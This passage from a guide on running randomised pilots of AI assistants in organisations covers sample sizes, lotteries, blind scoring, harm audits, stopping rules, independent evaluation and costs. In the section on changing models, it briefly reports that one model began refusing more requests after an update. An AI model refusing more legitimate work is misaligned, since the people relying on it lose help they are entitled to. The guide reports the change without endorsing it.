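| Only 60% use it, and the rest save nothing | 6 | 1,600 |
| As above, but the agency assigns whole teams of ten | 6 | 2,320 |

All three rows assume a standard deviation of 60 minutes. If staff rarely use the tool, the pilot needs many more people, because halving the average difference quadruples the number required. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which agents with access to an AI assistant used it in only 21.5% of their chats. If full use would save 10 minutes, and the agency's staff used their assistant for the same share of their work, the average saving would be about 2 minutes. The agency would then need about 12,500 people per group, which is more than it employs.

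Logs from before the pilot can reduce the number of people needed. If people's earlier and later minutes have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49), and 816 people per group are enough instead of 1,600. A larger comparison group can also reduce the number of licences needed, since the people in it don't use any. If the logs cover all 10,000 staff, comparing about 880 people who have licences with everyone else is as precise as comparing two groups of 1,600.

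*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance level for new claims about AI's effects at 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the required sample size from 1,600 to about 2,660. It allows a looser level for trials with more than 1,000 people per group and a plan registered in advance. For a purchasing decision, 5% is still defensible, because rejecting a useful tool is also a serious mistake.

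### A lottery plus a random sample

The agency could choose the pilot's users at random from the whole staff. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (Chan, 2016) explains that when participants are chosen at random, the result applies to the whole population without further assumptions. But a simple random draw doesn't show how much volunteers differ from everyone else, which the agency needs to know if it might buy licences only for staff who ask for them.

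The agency therefore describes the assistant to all staff in the same words and invites applications. Suppose 2,000 people apply. It gives licences to 800 of them, chosen by lottery, and to another 800 chosen at random from the 8,000 who didn't apply. Everyone else goes without for six months and serves as the comparison group. The table shows a possible result.

| Group | Staff | Licences | Effect of being offered the tool, minutes saved a day | 95% confidence interval |
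|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 800 | 18 | 12.6 to 23.4 |
| Non-applicants | 8,000 | 800 | 3 | −1.4 to 7.4 |
| All staff, weighted by headcount | 10,000 | 1,600 | 6 | 2.3 to 9.7 |

Even with a perfect lottery, a pilot restricted to applicants would have found a saving of 18 minutes, three times the average for the whole staff. The average of 6 minutes is also misleading. A licence for a non-applicant costs £300 a year and saves time worth £225, so buying 10,000 licences would lose £600,000 a year on the 8,000 for non-applicants, even though the average is above the break-even point of 4 minutes. Under its rule, the agency buys licences for the applicants only.

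The estimate for non-applicants is imprecise. If their true saving is 3 minutes, there is about a one in three chance that the pilot's estimate will be 4 minutes or more and the agency will buy licences for them by mistake. The agency would lose fairly little money per person, because the true saving is close to the break-even point.

Non-applicants may also gain more than applicants. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, ran a randomised trial in which people who preferred to work from home were 27% less productive there than in the office, compared with 13% for people who preferred the office. Preference was a poor guide to who would do well at home, and AI enthusiasts can similarly misjudge how well they will do with AI.

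The agency should draw the 800 lottery winners in advance and leave a licence unused if its winner turns it down. Many organisations instead work down a randomly ordered waiting list until all the places are taken. *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2015) showed that this makes people with and without an offer hard to compare. Offers stop when somebody accepts the last place, so the last person to get an offer is always willing, and the group with offers contains a higher share of willing people than the group without. The distortion is small in one lottery for 800 licences, but it can be large if each team runs its own list for one or two licences.

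Managers may refuse to give licences to people who didn't ask for them. The agency can still hold the lottery among applicants and collect background data on all staff. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) recommends including people who were never invited. Analysts can then give more weight to applicants who resemble the rest of the staff in job, grade and time spent on email, though this won't correct for any difference in keenness.

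### People, teams, start dates or encouragement

Randomising individuals gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people. It works best when users keep most of the benefit, as when they reply to an email faster. If an AI meeting summary also saved time for nine colleagues without licences, the estimate would be too low.

The agency can avoid this by assigning whole teams, but it then needs more people, because colleagues share a manager and a workload and so tend to have similar results. For teams of m people, the required number rises by a factor of

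1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between members of the same team. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which turns 1,600 people into 2,320, or 232 teams per group. Assigning teams also reveals extra work, such as checking a colleague's longer drafts, as long as it stays within the team. The experiment by Dillon and colleagues could say little about whole teams, because few of the participants' close colleagues had Copilot.

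Randomising start dates suits an agency that has already decided to buy a tool. A researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this adds little burden, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway. The experiment measures the tool's effect only until the waiting group gets access, and its analysis needs the same care as that of any staggered rollout.

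If everyone already has the tool, the agency can still randomise encouragement, such as a training session or a reminder from a manager. But this requires a very large sample. If encouragement raises use from 40% to 60% and the tool saves each user 10 minutes, the groups differ by an average of 2 minutes, and the formula gives a required sample of 14,400 people in each group. The result also applies only to people who respond to encouragement, who may gain less than those already using the tool.

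Pushing employees harder to use an AI tool helps a pilot less than it seems to. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that required employees to use its AI assistant. The share who had ever tried it rose from 14.8% to 46% in a month, but a single query was enough to count, and some people may have been filling a quota. Even if all the new users had saved 10 minutes a day, a trial that randomised the requirement would have needed about 5,900 people per group to detect the effect.

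### Time from logs, quality from blind scoring

The logs should cover all routine work, including time in the assistant's own window, so that email work done there isn't counted as time saved. Counting total minutes also includes the time people spend on extra tasks they take on because they have the tool.

To measure quality, the evaluators take a random sample of finished work, such as letters, briefings and spreadsheets, from both groups each week. The sample then reflects the ordinary mix of tasks, and no champion can choose tasks that suit the assistant. The evaluators remove names and signs of AI use, shuffle the documents and give them to experts outside the teams in the pilot to score. Two experts should score some of the same documents to show whether they agree on what counts as a serious error.

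With 500 documents from each group, and serious errors in about 10% of ordinary work, the margin of error on the difference in error rates is about 4 percentage points. The agency can require the confidence interval to exclude an increase of 5 points, but an increase of one point would probably go unnoticed.

The agency still needs a survey for things that logs can't record, such as exhaustion. Suppose 640 of the 1,600 licence holders answer, and 70% of them want to keep the tool. The evaluators then draw 192 of the 960 non-respondents at random and phone them, with paid time to answer, instead of sending everybody a third reminder. If 30% of this group want to keep the tool, the estimate for all licence holders is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%, or 46%. This works only if nearly all of the 192 answer, which is realistic for such a small group. The agency should also set the end date of every licence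 before the survey and tell users that their answers can't extend it.

### Looking for harm

Each month, the evaluators draw 100 of the assistant's drafts at random and compare them with their sources to find mistakes and omissions. They also compare the drafts with the finished documents. This gives an error rate for the assistant and another for the finished documents.

Evaluators can measure how well people check drafts by planting errors in them. In a hypothetical test, evaluators put one known mistake, such as a wrong date or a missing condition, into each of 200 drafts, and users catch 140 of them. The detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If users also report 14 genuine serious errors, and they report every error they catch, about 20 probably occurred and users missed six. The detection rate is also the d needed for the rule-of-three limit, 3 ÷ (n × d).

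The evaluators must intercept every planted error before the draft goes out. They should also tell users that some drafts will contain mistakes. This is fair, but it probably makes users more careful than usual. The 70% catch rate is therefore probably higher than it would be on an ordinary working day, unless the planted errors are harder to spot than real ones.

People without licences should also be able to report problems, since they receive the summaries and letters. The evaluators can send the same short questionnaire to recipients of work from both groups, without saying who used AI. *Principles and Guidelines* likewise recommends collecting data on harms from both groups in the same way, and watching for people who drop out, since they may be leaving because of a problem.

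The pilot should include risky uses, such as letters about benefit decisions, if the rollout would allow them. A second official can check every such letter before it goes out. The agency can then count each mistake that only the second official catches as one that would have reached a claimant.

Stopping rules define in advance when harm outweighs the value of continuing. The agency stops the pilot at once if the assistant shows a confidential file to the wrong person. It pauses the pilot if five or more of the 100 finished documents in a monthly audit contain a serious error. Normally, 1% of these documents do. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of a needless pause over six months is about 2%. If it rises to 8%, the next audit has a 91% chance of triggering a pause.

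The agency shouldn't stop the pilot early because the time savings look good. If analysts test the result five times during the pilot, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant difference at least once, compared with 5% for a single test.

### Keeping advocates away from the verdict

The team that runs the tool should train users and fix faults, but a separate evaluator should choose the users, analyse the data and write the report. For its larger programmes, the UK government has the Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint Treasury and Cabinet Office unit whose job is to scrutinise and challenge departments' evaluations. An agency without such a unit could use its internal auditors or swap analysts with another agency. The tool's team can correct factual errors in the draft report but shouldn't be able to block publication.

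The evaluator publicly registers a dated plan before the first licence goes out. The plan states one main outcome, the groups that the report will compare, the rules for leaving anyone out and the 4-minute threshold. Without a plan, an advocate can look through ten unrelated outcomes for a favourable one. Even if the tool does nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant.

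The agency also commits to a publication date whatever the result, and puts its right to publish in the supplier contract. Of the 16 AI trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. One researcher had found that contracts could protect the right to publish, although a small customer may not have the bargaining power to insist on this.

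Finally, the purchase decision has to come after the report. Suppliers often offer a discount that expires before then. The agency can ask for an option to buy at the discounted price until two months after publication. If the supplier refuses, the agency can count the lost discount as part of the pilot's cost.

### Where official guidance agrees and where it falls short

The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI, a supplement to the Treasury's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, supports much of this design. The government tells evaluators to consider randomised trials first, collect data before the rollout and record which AI model people used. In one invented example from the guidance, a department randomly chooses the early users of a document-summarising tool, and an independent expert scores a random selection of briefings without knowing which ones involved AI.

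In the same example, the evaluators involve the delivery team closely in the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. The guidance recommends this because it helps the team improve the tool quickly, but it also gives people who want the tool to succeed a role in every step of the evaluation.

Another example in the guidance shows how comparing percentages can miss a harm. Grant officers with an AI fraud detector reject 10% of 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, and the guidance concludes that the tool did not cause more legitimate applications to fail. But if that share is 2%, 40 appeals succeed with the tool and 20 without it, so twice as many people were wrongly refused. Neither figure includes applicants who never appealed, and finding those who were wrongly refused would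 require an audit of a random sample of rejected applications.

The May 2026 update of the Magenta Book made transparency the default and encouraged departments to register their plans, in proportion to the project. According to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the Evaluation Task Force led the update and outside experts reviewed it. The update comes closer to addressing advocacy than the guidance on AI does.

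The Playbook has strong decision rules but does less to guard against enthusiasm. The Cabinet Office lists building enthusiasm among the benefits of testing an idea. In its example of a children's health project in Liverpool, one of the test's three objectives is to find ways to fund the project afterwards. Planning for success is sensible, but a team that is already looking for long-term funding will find it harder to recommend stopping.

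DECIDE-AI (2022) sets out what researchers should report when they first try an AI system for clinical decisions with real patients. Following it can make a small early study easier to judge, but doesn't make the study's users more typical. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* reports that the experts behind DECIDE-AI disagreed about whether developers should change a system during its evaluation, because changes can make the results harder to interpret.

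### Cost, changing models and staff who want to keep AI

A good trial can be expensive. In one described by METR (2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory biology tasks with or without AI. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though METR argues that finding capable staff was a bigger obstacle than money. An office pilot is much simpler because the work and the logs already exist.

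In the invented agency, 1,600 licences for six months cost £240,000. If the evaluators, scoring and audits add £140,000, the total is £380,000, about an eighth of the £3 million a year that licences for everyone would cost. The agency would have to pay for the licences in any pilot of this size.

Delay may cost more. Each applicant's licence yields a net gain of £1,050 a year, so making 1,200 applicants wait six months loses about £630,000. Buying licences for everyone under a three-year contract would lose £1.8 million on the non-applicants, so the wait is worth it in this example. If the supplier allowed cancellation at a month's notice, the agency could reasonably give every applicant a licence at once and run the trial only among the others.

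AI models also change during trials. Developers launched four new frontier models while the biology trial was running. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that one model began to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all users at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The agency should ask the supplier for notice of updates, record their dates and report results month by month. When a much better version arrives, the agency can give it to a random half of the licence holders first and measure what the upgrade adds.

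A small change in the model is unlikely to reverse a result far from the threshold. If applicants save 18 minutes, the agency doesn't need to repeat the trial after each update. But if non-applicants save 3 minutes, a better model could push them past the 4-minute threshold, and a new trial a year later with a few hundred randomly drawn people would be worth paying for.

Staff who refuse to work without AI are a harder problem, as METR found with software developers. The agency avoids most of this problem by running the trial before anyone has the assistant, so nobody has to give it up. The comparison group keeps whatever tools it already has, including free chatbots if the rules allow them, because the agency would be paying only for what the assistant adds to those tools.

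Some people in the comparison group may use forbidden tools anyway. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that offering an amnesty at the end to participants who admit this helps to reveal it. Some trials then exclude those participants, but the agency should keep them in their assigned group.

A good pilot is harder to design once staff depend on AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, which more people might accept, and trials that give everyone the same task. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

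### A version for thirty people

A charity with 30 office staff can't form groups of 1,600, but it can randomise days. Each morning for eight weeks, it randomly decides, separately for each person, whether they may use the assistant that day. This produces 1,200 person-days, about half of them with access to the assistant. If one person's daily minutes vary with a standard deviation of 60, that is just enough to detect a saving of 10 minutes a day. If people use the assistant on only 60% of the days they are allowed to, the charity needs about 3,200 person-days, or five months.

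The UK government's guidance suggests a pilot in which 12 grant officers switch between working with and without AI over 20 days, with half of them using it each day. It counts 60 officer-days in each group, but six officers a day for 20 days makes 120. The guidance also warns that switching back and forth could confuse people. An organisation could instead choose at random, case by case, which letters staff may draft with AI.

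A board member or a colleague from another charity can randomly choose the days for AI use, hold the decision rule and score 40 documents from each condition without knowing which involved AI. This requires little more than the licences and a few days' work.

The result would apply to those 30 people, in their current jobs, during those weeks. It would miss benefits that appear only after months of steady use, and the estimated saving could be wrong if finishing work quickly on an AI day left less to do on the next. With 40 documents in each condition, the margin of error on serious errors is about 13 percentage points, so the pilot could detect a very large increase in them but not a modest one. If staff used the assistant 3,000 times without a serious harm, and any such harm would have been noticed, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. This may be enough evidence for a purchase of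 £9,000 a year that the charity can cancel, but it would not be enough to let the assistant answer people in crisis without a human check.
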